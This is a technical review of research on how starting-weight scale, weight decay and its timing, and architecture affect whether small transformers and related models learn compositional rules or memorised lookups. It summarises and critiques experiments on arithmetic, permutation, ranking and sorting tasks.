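They also compared inputs that have the same answer but different keys and operations. For example, 36 with the pair (3,3) and 30 with the pair (2,2) both give 32. In the compositional network, such inputs produced almost parallel vectors at the last position after the second attention step, so the rest of the network could handle them the same way. In the swap network, the vectors had little in common, which suggests that the final layer had to store the answers separately. This is evidence against the swap network having composed every pair except 3 and 4, because a network that composed the others would probably represent equal results similarly.

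In the compositional network, combinations of key and first operation that gave the same result had similar vectors at the first anchor's position. So the network represented something like f(x), even though training included no target for the first step's result.

In the circuit that Zhang and colleagues describe, each anchor receives the original key, and the two results are combined only afterwards. The network could therefore compute x − 8 and x − 2 separately and then add the two changes, rather than feed f(x) into the second operation. This works for additions but not for "add 3" and "double", because the amount that doubling adds depends on the number it acts on. The solution still counts as compositional because the network represents each primitive separately and combines them, but the evidence does not show that it performs the steps in order.

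The attention maps show only where information could travel, and the answer may not depend on all of that information. Both circuits come from selected two-layer networks with one attention head, so they cannot show how often deeper or larger networks use the same routes.

In a related experiment from the anchor-function paper, Zhang and colleagues trained ten-layer transformers on 15 of the 16 pairs, all with their true targets, and read the network's output after each token. After the first anchor, the output was the result of applying that operation twice. After the second anchor, the network undid one of the two applications and applied the second operation. For example, if the first operation was +5 and the second +1, the output would go from x to x + 10 and then to x + 6.

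This could be a recoded intermediate value of the kind described earlier. A simpler possibility is that the network averages the anchors it has seen so far and doubles the result. That would give exactly these outputs, because after the first anchor the average includes only one operation. Training scored only the last position, so the earlier outputs didn't have to be meaningful. Smaller models in the same study were less regular and went through several different sequences of outputs for the same pair.

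### Holding out both orders

The deliberate mistake in the 2024 data let researchers distinguish the two rules, but it also made composing harder to learn. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) removed the mistake. It kept the four operations and held out both (3,4) and (4,3), so all 14 trained pairs followed the compositional rule and there was no reversed pair to copy. The correct answer for either held-out order is x − 10.

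They trained a GPT-2 model with ten layers and ten attention heads, using three runs per setting. With weight decay fixed, they found three phases as the starting weights became smaller:

- In phase 1, the network did poorly on both trained and held-out pairs.
- In phase 2, it did well on new inputs for the trained pairs but poorly on the held-out ones.
- In phase 3, it did well on both.

Stronger weight decay also moved networks towards phase 3.

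Accuracy alone cannot show whether a phase 2 network has learned separate mappings for (1,2) and (2,1) or a single one for both, so the researchers also measured commutativity. They swapped the two held-out anchors, kept the key and the random numbers fixed, and checked whether the output stayed the same, correct or not. They classed a network's commutativity as poor if its output stayed the same less than 70% of the time.

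Phase 2 contained both kinds of network. With larger starting weights, networks often gave different answers for the two orders, as they would if they looked up each pair separately. With smaller starting weights, they usually gave the same wrong answer for both. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) therefore divides the results into four patterns.

| Starting weights | New inputs to trained pairs | Held-out pairs | Same output in both orders | Probable solution |
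|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | Poor | Poor | Not part of the description | Memorised examples |
| Large | Good | Poor | No | One mapping per ordered pair |
| Smaller | Good | Poor | Yes | One mapping per unordered pair |
| Smallest | Good | Good | Yes | Four operations |

The networks in the third row had never seen 3 and 4 together in either order, so they had no answer to copy, but they still gave both orders the same output. They had apparently learned to ignore order in general, as the merging circuit would. In 2024, ignoring order would have produced the copied answer, 44.

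The commutativity measure is useful only alongside the accuracy scores. Every network that answers both held-out pairs correctly passes, because the correct answers are equal. A network that ignored the anchors and repeated the key would also pass. High accuracy on the trained pairs rules out a network that always ignores the anchors, but not one that ignores them only for an unfamiliar pair.

### What the masking tests add

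Zhang and colleagues then blocked selected connections in two-layer networks by changing the attention weights after the networks computed them. They wanted to see what was left when a token's information could no longer reach the output.

The first test masked the key, leaving the anchor pair and the random numbers. The resulting output vectors overlapped heavily in phase 1. In phase 2, each ordered pair had its own cluster when the starting weights were larger, but reversed pairs shared a cluster when they were smaller. This matches the commutativity results and supports the division of phase 2. The test cannot distinguish the commutative networks in phase 2 from those in phase 3, since both ignore order.

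The second test masked the second anchor, leaving the key and the first operation. Four different inputs can then have the same first result. For example, 43 + 5, 47 + 1, 50 − 2 and 56 − 8 all equal 48. In phase 3, inputs with the same first result had similar output vectors. In phase 2 they mostly did not, even in networks that had learned to ignore order.

This is good evidence that phase 3 networks reuse what they have learned about a single operation. Zhang and colleagues also claim that these networks compute the answer step by step. But similar vectors would also appear in a network that added the effects of both operations in parallel, or one that summed −2 and −8 before using the key. With one anchor masked, any of these networks would compute the key plus a single change. The measurements also show only how similar the vectors are, not whether the answer changes predictably, and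 masking puts the network in conditions that never occurred in training.

The 2025 study also tested for shared operations without looking inside the network. The researchers changed the targets of some pairs to break the compositional rule, but each pair still had the same target as its reverse. They reasoned that a network that relies on four shared operations should need more training as the number of exceptions grows, while a network that stores ten separate mappings should hardly be affected. The results matched this prediction in nine trials per setting. Networks with small starting weights took longer to fit data with more exceptions, while networks with large starting weights took about the same time regardless of the number of exceptions.

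In another experiment, only (1,2) and (2,1) had false targets. The network with small starting weights learned these two pairs slowly, but it was also slow on (1,1) and (2,2), whose targets were still correct. If the network looked up each pair separately, an error in one entry should not affect another. The delay makes sense if all four pairs depend on the same two operations. It shows how the network learns rather than which circuit it ends up with, but unlike the plots of vectors, it does not depend on a choice of what to measure inside the network.

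### Changing how the network mixes tokens

If the swap solution arises because attention merges the anchors regardless of order, an architecture that mixes them differently should favour a different solution. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, using Mamba, an attention-free alternative to the transformer. Mamba first passes the sequence through a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. A state space model can then carry information over longer distances.

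Mamba was also trained on the 2024 task, including the false target for (3,4). With small starting weights, it favoured composing at almost every depth, averaged over three runs. With large starting weights, it learned neither to compose nor to copy the reversed pair.

The convolution gives each position its own weight. For two neighbouring tokens with vectors v₃ and v₄, it computes something like c₁v₃ + c₂v₄ for one order and c₁v₄ + c₂v₃ for the other. These differ unless c₁ = c₂, so the mixture normally preserves the order. When Chen and colleagues set all the convolution weights to 1, Mamba switched to the swap solution even with small starting weights, so small starting weights are not enough to make a network compose on this task. When they added a convolution to a transformer, it shifted from swapping towards composing.

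They also intervened inside trained Mamba networks. Blocking the state space model from passing on the key and the anchors left the answers almost unchanged. Another test used two sequences that were identical except that one contained the anchors (4,3) and the other contained a different pair. They ran the network on the second sequence, but replaced its activity just after the convolution, at the positions following the anchors, with activity from the first. For nearly every pair, the output changed to the answer for (4,3). Together, these tests show that the convolution carries the information that determines the answer, which attention maps alone could not establish. However, the inserted activity already contained information about the key and both anchors, so the test cannot show whether the network had computed one operation before the other.

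The switch caused by equal convolution weights also has two possible explanations. The network may have stopped composing and learned a mapping for each unordered pair, or it may have learned the four operations but lost the information it needed to restrict the exception to (3,4). A network that cannot detect order must give (3,4) and (4,3) the same answer, which training has fixed at x − 6. Repeating the test with both orders held out would help distinguish these explanations, because a network that still composed would answer x − 10.

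## Why does the size of the starting weights change the solution?

A network that starts with large weights can fit its training data by changing each weight only slightly, while one that starts with small weights has to build most of its final weights during training. Take a network whose output is uvx, where x is the input and u and v are its only weights. Suppose training has to raise uv by 1. If u and v both start at 10, they move to about 10.05, a change of half a percent. If they both start at 0.1, they grow to about 1.005, ten times their starting size.

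### Fixed features and shared directions

A feature is a number that a hidden unit computes from the input. If the starting weights are large, training leaves the features close to their random starting values and mostly changes how the network adds them up. The network then behaves like a kernel model, which keeps its features fixed. The kernel K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) measures how similar two inputs are, where φ(x) is the list of features for x. For a new input x, the model outputs Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ), a weighted sum of x's similarities to the training inputs xᵢ.

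Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, contrast this kernel regime with the feature-learning regime, in which training changes the features substantially. Large starting weights or very wide layers lead to the kernel regime, while small starting weights or narrow layers lead to feature learning. The kernel regime is a limiting case, so a real transformer with large starting weights may only partly resemble it.

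Small starting weights also let a few directions in weight space grow much larger than the rest, because the fastest-growing directions have more time to get ahead. In the example, u grows at a rate proportional to v, and v at a rate proportional to u, so both grow exponentially at first. In a larger network, each direction grows at its own rate, depending on how much it helps reduce the loss. Suppose one direction grows at rate 1 and another at rate 0.5. If both start at 0.001, the first takes 6.9 units of time to reach 1, and by then the second has reached only 0.03. If both start at 0.5, the first reaches 1 after 0.7 units, when the second is already at 0.71.

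Many neurons then end up pointing the same way. As *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* explains, the equation that governs a neuron's direction early in training may have only a few stable points. If the layer has more neurons than stable points, many neurons will move towards the same ones. This clustering is condensation, and it makes a large network act like a smaller one. For example, if two ReLU units have incoming weights w and 2w and outgoing weights a and b, then

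a·ReLU(w·x) + b·ReLU(2w·x) = (a + 2b)·ReLU(w·x),

so a single unit could do the work of both. *On the dynamics of three-layer neural networks* (2024) describes condensed networks in these terms, as networks that represent the target with fewer effective neurons.

Most of the mathematics covers networks much simpler than transformers. *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) maps the starting conditions that produce condensation for a wide class of smooth units. According to its introduction, a condensed large network has at least as many ways to reduce its loss as the small network it imitates, which may make it easier to train. But early condensation harms the final result in one case mentioned in the overview, and Ali found that very small starting weights made composing less reliable.

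Zhang and colleagues further hypothesise that condensation favours compositional solutions. If training favours the fewest distinct directions that fit the data, it should favour a few reusable operations over a separate mapping for every pair.

### Measuring how many directions a network uses

Zhang and colleagues measured this with stable rank, which estimates how many directions a matrix of weights makes substantial use of. For a matrix A,

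stable rank = ‖A‖F² / ‖A‖₂².

The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix A, ‖A‖F², is the sum of its squared entries. The spectral norm, ‖A‖₂, is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector.

For the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), the squared entries sum to 2. The matrix leaves every vector's length unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1 and its stable rank is 2. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the squared entries sum to 10. It stretches (1, 1) to (3, 3) and stretches no vector by a larger factor, so its spectral norm is 3 and its stable rank is 10/3², or about 1.1. Both matrices have an ordinary rank of 2, but the second matrix's rows point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

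In the experiment that held out both orders of a pair, Zhang and colleagues compared the matrix that produces the queries in the first attention layer across three initialisation scales, with weight decay fixed.

| Starting weights | Solution | Neurons' incoming weights | Number embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Poor even on trained pairs | Little similarity | No clear order |
| Medium | Mappings for whole pairs | Mild clustering | No clear order |
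| Small | Separate operations | A few tight clusters | Regular pattern |

Stable rank fell in the same order across a wider grid of starting weights and weight decay, averaged over three seeds. Settings that led to the same type of solution also had similar stable ranks.

When Zhang and colleagues plotted the composing network's embeddings in two dimensions, the numbers were arranged in steps of 3 in one direction and steps of 4 in another. The researchers suggest that this reflects the operations +5, +1, −2 and −8, because the difference between any two of them is a sum of 3s, 4s or both. If so, the embeddings had adapted to this set of operations and not just to the order of the numbers.

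### How the first training steps separate tokens

Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025) point out in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* that condensation may explain why a network prefers few rules, but not how it learns them during training. Their own explanation starts with the embeddings.

In one experiment, two-layer transformers trained on two kinds of operation token at once. For ten "reasoning" tokens, the answer was the key plus the values of the two tokens that followed it. For ten "memory" tokens, the answer was a random number, fixed for each combination of key and tokens. With large starting weights, a network learned both kinds at nearly the same speed and made no progress on a held-out pair of reasoning tokens. With small starting weights, it learned the sums much faster than the random answers, and its loss on the held-out pair fell too.

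Yao and colleagues explain the difference by working out the first changes to each token's embedding, initially in a simplified network without attention. When all the weights are tiny, the network gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary about the same probability of being the answer, 1/V. The embedding wₛ of a token s then changes at the rate

dwₛ/dt = rₛ(Pₛ − 1/V)M.

rₛ is how often token s appears, and Pₛ lists how often each answer occurs in the training examples that contain s. The formula subtracts 1/V from every entry of Pₛ. M, a product of later weight matrices, is the same for every token, so two tokens' embeddings can move in different directions only if their answers are distributed differently.

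Suppose the keys are the numbers 1 to 10. "Add 1" gives the answers 2 to 11 and "add 2" gives 3 to 12, so they share nine of their ten answers and their embeddings move in similar directions. "Add 8" gives 9 to 18 and shares only three answers with "add 1", so their embeddings move in less similar directions. The closer two operations are, the more similar their embeddings become. The memory tokens' random answers cover the same range evenly, so the tokens all have the same distribution. Their embeddings therefore all move the same way and barely distinguish one token from another.

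The same thing happens in a transformer. With tiny weights, attention scores are close to zero, so the first layer gives each position nearly the plain average of the tokens up to that point. Yao and colleagues found that the strongest direction in the value matrix lined up with the embeddings of the reasoning tokens and was nearly perpendicular to those of the memory tokens. The network therefore passed on information about the reasoning tokens but lost most of the information about the memory tokens.

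A second memory task also tested the theory. Its answers were still random, but each came from a range that depended on the key and the operation tokens. The network learned this task much faster than the original one, although neither has a rule to find. Small starting weights therefore seem to favour tokens whose answers have distinctive statistics. Arithmetic rules usually produce such statistics, but a token's answers can have them without following a rule.

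In Ali's task, each operation rearranges 16 symbols, so any pair of operations maps the 16 keys to 16 different symbols. This gives all the operations the same even distribution of answers, just like the memory tokens. The formula gives their embeddings the same initial direction, yet Ali's networks could still learn to compose the operations. The embedding theory can therefore explain an early advantage for additions, but composition does not depend on that advantage. The formula also applies only while the network's outputs are close to uniform, so it doesn't determine which solution training will reach.

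Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. They trained GPT-2 on a mixture of PrOntoQA, which contains logic questions with written-out reasoning, and TinyStories, which contains simple children's stories. The loss fell much faster on the logic questions. Early in training, the average cosine similarity between token embeddings was 0.123 for PrOntoQA and 0.531 for TinyStories. The two datasets differ in many other ways, such as vocabulary and repetition, so this comparison supports the theory less directly than the second memory task does.

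### What fixed features can compose

Lippl and Stachenfeld asked how well a model could handle new combinations if its features never changed. They assumed that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is more similar to a blue circle than to a blue square. They proved that the model's answer is then a sum of values, one for each component of the input and one for each combination of those components that occurred in training. They call such models conjunction-wise additive.

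For a trained pair with components a and b, the model's answer is f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b). The last term works like a lookup table, so the model can fit any training data. For an unseen pair, that term is missing, so the answer is f₁(a) + f₂(b).

In the earlier table of "add 3" and "double", the three known answers for x = 5 are 11, 16 and 20. If a fixed-feature model fits them without using the lookup term, it fills the missing cell with 11 + 20 − 16 = 15, which is neither the compositional answer, 13, nor the swap answer, 16. If all the operations are additions, the same method gives the right answer. A fixed-feature model could therefore in principle pass the held-out test in the arithmetic task, so passing does not prove that the network changed its features during training.

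In practice the model may fail even when a sum can solve the task. Lippl and Stachenfeld identified two reasons.

The first is a memorisation leak. Training a kernel model by gradient descent gives the solution with the smallest total squared weights among all those that fit the data. That solution usually uses all the available features, including the lookup term. The lookup term contributes nothing on an unseen pair, so part of the answer is missing.

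Lippl and Stachenfeld worked out the size of the loss for a task in which each component has a hidden value and the answer is the sum of two values. The training set contains every pair in which at least one component comes from a chosen set of p components. If the average value is zero both in this set and overall, the model multiplies the correct answer for an unseen pair by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

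where S measures how strongly the features represent each component on its own. It is 0.5 if the features represent only single components, and lower if they also represent pairs. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is about 0.67, so the model gives about 4.7 for 3 + 4. With p = 3, m rises to 0.86 and the answer to 6.

Image networks trained to add pictures of digits made the same kind of error. Their answers to unseen pairs were too close to zero, and larger training sets reduced the error. The exact formula did not fit. The networks' features changed during training, so they were not in the kernel regime. A memorisation leak can evidently occur even with at least some feature learning.

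The second problem is shortcut bias. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's example, an input's category, 1 or 2, depends on the first of two features in context 1 and on the second in context 2. A context token indicates which context applies. Each feature has six values, three for each category. In the hardest version of the test, the training data leave out all nine combinations in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. This leaves 27 training examples per context, of which 18 belong to category 1 in context 1 and 18 belong to category 2 in context 2. A model can therefore get two thirds of the training examples right from the context alone and memorize the rest. But every held-out example has the opposite answer, so this shortcut scores 0% on them.

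Whether a kernel model took the context shortcut depended on how strongly its features represented the context, the useful pairs and whole inputs. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that feature-learning networks with small starting weights also failed the hardest version of the task because of this shortcut, although they solved two easier versions that left out fewer combinations.

Feature learning did make a difference in a task that no sum can solve. The network had to determine whether two items belonged to the same hidden group, where A, B and C formed one group and D, E and F the other. A sum f₁(first item) + f₂(second item) would have to be positive for the pairs (A, B) and (D, E) and negative for (A, E) and (D, B). But both sets of pairs have the same total, f₁(A) + f₂(B) + f₁(D) + f₂(E), which can't be both positive and negative.

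Lippl and Stachenfeld trained the same kind of network on this task with different starting scales. Networks in the kernel regime learned the training pairs but failed on new ones, while feature-learning networks got the new ones right. In the successful networks, a unit had the same weights for all items in a group, so a unit that had learned (A, B) and (B, C) also worked for (A, C). These results are clearer evidence that small starting weights can help a network generalise than the stable ranks are, because the mathematics shows why fixed features must fail and the trained weights show how the other networks succeeded. However, the task involves group membership rather than a sequence of operations.

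### A rule with one exception

The 2024 arithmetic data contained a deliberate exception, the wrong target for the pair (3,4). Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, studied how an exception affects learning a rule in a simpler setting. They trained models to compare neighbouring items in an ordered list, where item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3, and so on. One extra comparison contradicted the order. In a list of nine, for example, item 6 beat item 4, which created a loop of items 4, 5 and 6. They tested whether a model could learn the exception and still correctly judge unseen pairs outside the loop.

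They proved that a kernel model handles the task with a rank for each item and a lookup term for each trained pair. For an unseen pair of items j and k, the output is the difference in ranks, rⱼ − rₖ. For a trained pair it is

m·y + (1 − m)(rⱼ − rₖ),

where y is the correct answer (+1 or −1) and m is between 0 and 1. The value of m is larger if the features represent pairs strongly and smaller if the penalty on large weights is strong.

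The exception distorts the ranks even with a lookup term, because the smallest total weights come from a compromise between the two parts. Inside the loop, the ranks usually rise where they should fall. The distortion also lowers the ranks of the items before the loop and raises those of the items after it. If it is large enough, the model wrongly predicts that item 7 beats item 3, although neither item is part of the exception. This happens if the features represent pairs too strongly or the weight penalty is too strong. The same models never make such errors when the list has no exception.

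Cheng and Lippl then fine-tuned four language models on made-up rankings of sports teams or poker hands. The models generally did better than chance on unseen pairs from the same side of the loop. On pairs from opposite sides, their accuracy varied widely, and some models were wrong more often than right. When the researchers trained only the final layer of one model, increasing the penalty eventually made its answers for items 3 and 7 systematically wrong, as the theory predicts.

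For the arithmetic task, this suggests that a network cannot store the wrong target for (3,4) without changing the two operations. That fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that false targets for one pair slowed the learning of other pairs with the same operations.

An additive model does not explain why some networks copied the reversed pair's answer. Suppose the model assigns each operation one number for first place and another for second place, and chooses the numbers that give the least squared error on the fifteen trained pairs. Without the exception, which is the wrong target of −6 for (3,4), the model changes the key by −10 for the held-out pair (4,3). With the exception, the change is about −10.4, which is further from the copied answer of −6. So the exception alone would not move an additive model towards the swap solution. To copy the answer, a network needs features that treat the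 two orders of a pair alike, such as those that attention produces when it merges the two operations.

Cheng and Lippl's result also complicates the advice to use weight decay. In the arithmetic experiments, stronger weight decay usually helped networks compose, but in the ranking task a stronger penalty could reverse correct answers to unseen pairs. The difference may arise because the ranking task used kernel models, whose features are fixed and so could not change under the penalty.

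### A circle that became a triangle

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of starting weights in a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The images varied in colour, shape and size, but the training data contained only four of the eight combinations: small red triangles, small blue triangles, large red triangles and large blue circles. An earlier study had found that a model trained on these images drew a triangle when prompted for a small red circle, and that further training did not fix this.

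The training data don't fully determine what the shape label means, because every circle is also large and blue. A model could learn that the label controls the shape, or it could learn to draw circles only for the complete combination "large, blue, circle". With the default starting weights, the model drew triangles when given the labels for small and large red circles. As Zhang and colleagues made the starting weights smaller, the pictures gradually changed into the required circles.

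This suggests that the effect is not limited to transformers or arithmetic. But colour, shape and size are independent properties of one picture, so the model doesn't have to apply one operation to the result of another. The evidence is also a series of sample pictures, which shows that smaller starting weights can correct the error, but not how reliably.

### Does the simpler solution win?

Zhang and colleagues describe the compositional solution as simpler and suggest that this is why small starting weights lead to it. But which solution is simpler depends on the measure. Composing requires fewer stored mappings than a pair lookup, but it may need more layers or steps because one operation can have to finish before the next begins.

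Even the size of the weights doesn't give a fixed ranking. In Cheng and Lippl's model, the total squared weight is

2‖r‖²/(1 − α) + ‖t‖²/α,

where r contains the ranks, t contains the lookup terms, and α measures how strongly the features represent pairs. At α = 0.15, a typical value for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a unit of ‖r‖² costs about 2.4 and a unit of ‖t‖² about 6.7. At α = 0.8, the costs are 10 and 1.25. The same rule can therefore be cheaper than a lookup with one set of features and more expensive with another.

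Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) compared a simpler and a more complex solution in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 numbers, a task that one layer of attention can handle. All the networks learned to sort, but removing the second attention layer had no effect on accuracy in some and reduced it to almost zero in others. Only the more complex networks, which used both layers, also sorted longer lists almost perfectly.

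The two-layer solution worked better on longer lists because it could handle both small and large gaps between numbers. In a list of 16 numbers drawn from 1 to 256, neighbouring values in sorted order are about 15 apart on average, but in longer lists they are closer together. The one-layer solution made errors when values were very close, which rarely mattered in training. In the related task of finding the smallest number in a list, however, the one-layer solution worked better on longer lists, because the two-layer solution failed when many values were close to the minimum. The complexity of a solution therefore did not reliably predict whether it would generalise.

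Gatmiry and colleagues could also control which solution the networks learned by changing the relative size of the starting weights in the two layers. With a scale of 0.01 in both layers, 26 of 100 networks used both layers. All 100 did when the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's scale was raised to 0.012 instead. This is probably because the layer with larger weights has larger gradients and starts learning first. If the first layer solves the task early, the second has little left to learn.

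When the researchers changed the starting weights of both layers together, very large weights nearly always led to the one-layer solution, and very small ones led to each solution about half the time. So small starting weights did not favour the solution with fewer layers on this task. The comparison is limited because sorting is not the arithmetic task, and because the one-layer solution's failure on long lists disappeared when each layer had two attention heads. But it shows that starting weights can affect the outcome by determining which part of the network learns first, not only by limiting the network's overall complexity.

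The link between stable rank and composition is also weaker evidence than it appears, because stable rank depends partly on the starting weights. A trained matrix is the sum of its random starting values and the changes training makes. Suppose training adds the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) to a starting matrix with rows (s, 0) and (0, s). The stable rank of the result is 1 + s²/(2 + s)². For s = 0.1 this is about 1.002, and for s = 10 it is about 1.69, although training made the same change in both. Small starting weights can therefore lower the final stable rank without affecting what the network learned. Weight decay can do the same by shrinking what remains of the starting values.

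In 40 training runs, Ali kept the starting scale fixed and varied only weight decay and the seed. A fifth of the way through training, Ali used an index similar to stable rank to measure how evenly the value matrices used their available directions. The index could separate broad groups of runs, but accuracy on held-out pairs did not steadily improve as the matrices used fewer directions. To find out whether low rank causes composition, researchers would need to limit the rank directly while keeping the starting weights and weight decay the same.

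## When during training is the solution chosen?

A researcher must set the size of the starting weights before training, but can switch weight decay on or off at any step. Ali used this to look for when a network settles on a solution. On a task with random permutations, weight decay in the first quarter of training was no better than none. The same amount of decay in the second quarter raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 0.15 to 0.93.

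### Switching weight decay on and off

Ali's task combines eight operations, each a random rearrangement of 16 keys. Two such rearrangements have only about a 1 in 90 billion chance of commuting, so the alternative to composing here is a pair lookup rather than swapping, as in the arithmetic task.

Ali trained two-layer transformers for 20,000 steps on 45 pairs and tested them on the other 19. Ali applied weight decay either throughout training or at four times the strength during a 5,000-step window, so the total was the same.

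| Steps with weight decay | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 3 |
| 0 to 5,000 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 100 to 5,100 | 0.61 | 4 |
| 400 to 5,400 | 0.93 | 4 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.93 | 3 |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.735 | 3 |
| All 20,000, at a quarter of the strength | 0.91 | 3 |

Ali describes 0.15 as chance, although picking one of the 16 keys at random would score only about 0.06. Applying the same total decay within a 2,000-step window gave a similar pattern, with scores of 0.10 for an early window, 0.85 for a middle one and 0.50 for a late one.

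The paper reports the accuracy for the last window as 0.15 in its introduction but 0.735 in its results section. The higher number is more plausible because it appears again in the comparison of equal totals and the shorter late window also scored well above 0.15. If 0.735 is correct, decay can still change the solution in the last quarter of training, and only the early boundary of the window is sharp.

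Even the early boundary is hard to interpret. Ali concludes that decay in the first quarter of training does nothing, but the successful window from step 400 to step 5,400 has 92% of its decay in that quarter. Compared with the failed window, it leaves out the first 400 steps and adds 400 at the end, and either change could explain the improvement. Decay in the first 400 steps can't be enough to cause failure, at least at low strength, because constant decay includes those steps and still reaches 0.91. Comparing a window from 0 to 5,400 with one from 400 to 5,000 would separate the two explanations, but Ali always moved both ends together.

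The small number of seeds adds to the uncertainty. At the 100-step onset, four runs averaged 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.27, so their outcomes varied widely. Constant decay scored 0.91 in one experiment and 0.77 in another with the same settings. The gap between early and middle windows is much larger than this difference and appeared in every version of the experiment. With four layers, early decay scored 0.10 and the middle windows averaged about 0.50. With plain gradient descent and momentum instead of a version of Adam, the corresponding scores were 0.32 and 0.99.

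Constant decay did worse than a middle window in both of these variations, scoring 0.15 with four layers and 0.52 with plain gradient descent. Ali suggests that decay keeps shrinking the composing circuit after it forms. Other evidence also suggests that a network doesn't need decay to keep a general rule it has learned. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), a network that had learned to handle nested brackets stayed accurate after the researchers turned weight decay off.

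Ali used the most seeds to test the size of the starting weights, training 12 networks at each of four scales with decay in a favourable window. For a layer with 64 inputs, the standard deviation of the starting weights ranged from about 0.06 to 0.14. At the largest scale, all 12 networks scored at least 0.84 on held-out pairs. At the smallest, eight scored above 0.5 and the other four scored between 0.18 and 0.27. Some of the successful networks with small starting weights reached 0.99, so networks that start with small weights can learn to compose, but they did so less reliably within 20,000 steps.

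This conflicts with the usual advice to start with small weights, which came mainly from the addition task. Small starting weights help a network tell the operations apart early in training on addition, but not on permutations.

### A theory with two speeds

Ali explains the window as a competition between two circuits, a lookup and a composing circuit. The lookup forms quickly, and once it fits the training pairs, little error remains to drive the growth of the composing circuit. Weight decay then weakens the lookup, and the error returns. This makes the composing circuit grow, which removes the error. Decay before the lookup has formed shrinks both circuits equally, so it doesn't change which one the network learns.

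To derive this mathematically, Ali replaces the transformer with a sum of two paths. For key k and operations i and j, the output is

f(k, i, j) = Mᵢⱼeₖ + (uⱼᵀW₂uᵢ)W₁eₖ,

where eₖ is the embedding of the key and uᵢ and uⱼ are the embeddings of the operations. The first term is the lookup, with a separate matrix Mᵢⱼ for every pair. The second is meant to be the composing path, and its matrices W₁ and W₂ are the same for all pairs.

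While the weights are still near their starting values, the lookup learns at a rate that doesn't depend on the size of those values. The second path learns at a rate proportional to the square of their size, because W₁ and W₂ are multiplied together and the gradient of each is proportional to the other. Halving the starting weights therefore makes the second path learn four times more slowly. This fits the finding that networks with small starting weights succeed less often in a fixed number of steps.

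But the second path can't compose the operations. The expression in brackets is a single number, so for a given key, the path outputs the same vector W₁eₖ for every pair of operations, multiplied by that number. Suppose one pair should turn A into B and another should turn A into C. If the number is positive for both pairs, the path gives the same answer for both. A negative number reverses the vector and can produce a second set of answers, so the path can represent at most two mappings from keys to answers. The task has 64 pairs, and nearly all of them need different mappings.

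A path that composes would need a separate matrix for each operation, as in PⱼPᵢeₖ, where Pᵢ carries out operation i. It might also learn slowly from small starting weights, since it too multiplies trained matrices together, but Ali's proof doesn't cover this case.

A further problem with the theorem about early decay is that it applies only if the window ends before the lookup has formed, which Ali estimates takes 200 to 500 steps. In the experiment, decay failed in a window that ended at step 5,000. By this estimate, at least 90% of that window came after the lookup had formed, when decay should have worked, so the theorem does not explain the paper's most striking result.

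The argument for the middle windows doesn't fit the experiment's numbers either. It requires decay to shrink the lookup to less than half its full size, but while decay is on, the training loss keeps pulling the lookup back toward full size. According to a formula in the proof, the two balance when the lookup is at σ/(σ + λ) of its full size, where σ is its learning rate in the theory and λ is the strength of the decay. With the paper's values of σ = 0.27 and λ = 0.004, the lookup would keep 98.5% of its size.

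The theory also predicts that very late decay has no effect, which matches the score of 0.15 in the introduction but not the 0.735 in the results. The experimental evidence that timing has an effect is stronger than the support for the theory's explanation of why.

Independent evidence suggests that the speeds of memorising and generalising matter. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the two speeds separately for division modulo a prime. They timed memorisation by training small transformers on random answers, which follow no rule. They timed generalisation by training the same kind of model on real divisions and recording when it reached 99% accuracy on unseen ones.

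Memorisation time depended mainly on f, the fraction of the model's estimated storage capacity that the random answers would fill. Memorising the answers took about 12e^(11.1f) epochs, or passes through the training data. That is about 37 epochs when the answers fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. Larger models memorised the same data in fewer epochs because it filled a smaller fraction of their capacity.

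Small models learned the rule before they could have memorised the answers, so they did well on new divisions as soon as they fitted the training data. Larger models memorised first and generalised later, a delay known as grokking. The model size at which the measured times to learn the rule and to memorise the answers crossed predicted fairly well the size at which the delay began, though with a consistent offset. The larger models that showed this delay still reached high accuracy on new divisions, so in this task relative speed determined which solution came first but not which one the model ended up with.

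### Critical learning periods

Ali's experiment builds on research into critical learning periods, stages when a temporary change has a permanent effect. The idea comes from biology. A kitten with one eye covered early in life can permanently lose vision in that eye. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reported a similar effect in image classifiers. Blurring the training images did the most lasting damage at around 30 epochs, and blurring that began much later did little or none. There was no critical period for turning the images upside down, so the effect depends on what information is missing from the images.

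Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, applied the idea to weight decay and found the opposite of Ali's pattern. In image classifiers trained for 200 epochs, applying decay only during the first 100 epochs worked as well as applying it throughout. Delaying it by 50 epochs raised test error from 5% to 7%, and starting it near the end had no benefit.

The learning rate may be one reason for the difference. Ali reports a single learning rate for each optimiser, while Golatkar and colleagues reduced theirs by 3% every epoch, so after 100 epochs it was about a twentieth of its starting value. Their method multiplies the decay by the learning rate, so weight decay applied late in training also shrank the weights much more slowly. But they showed that the weights kept changing, and they found the same pattern when they lowered the learning rate in steps.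 A test with a constant rate was inconclusive because the network didn't converge.

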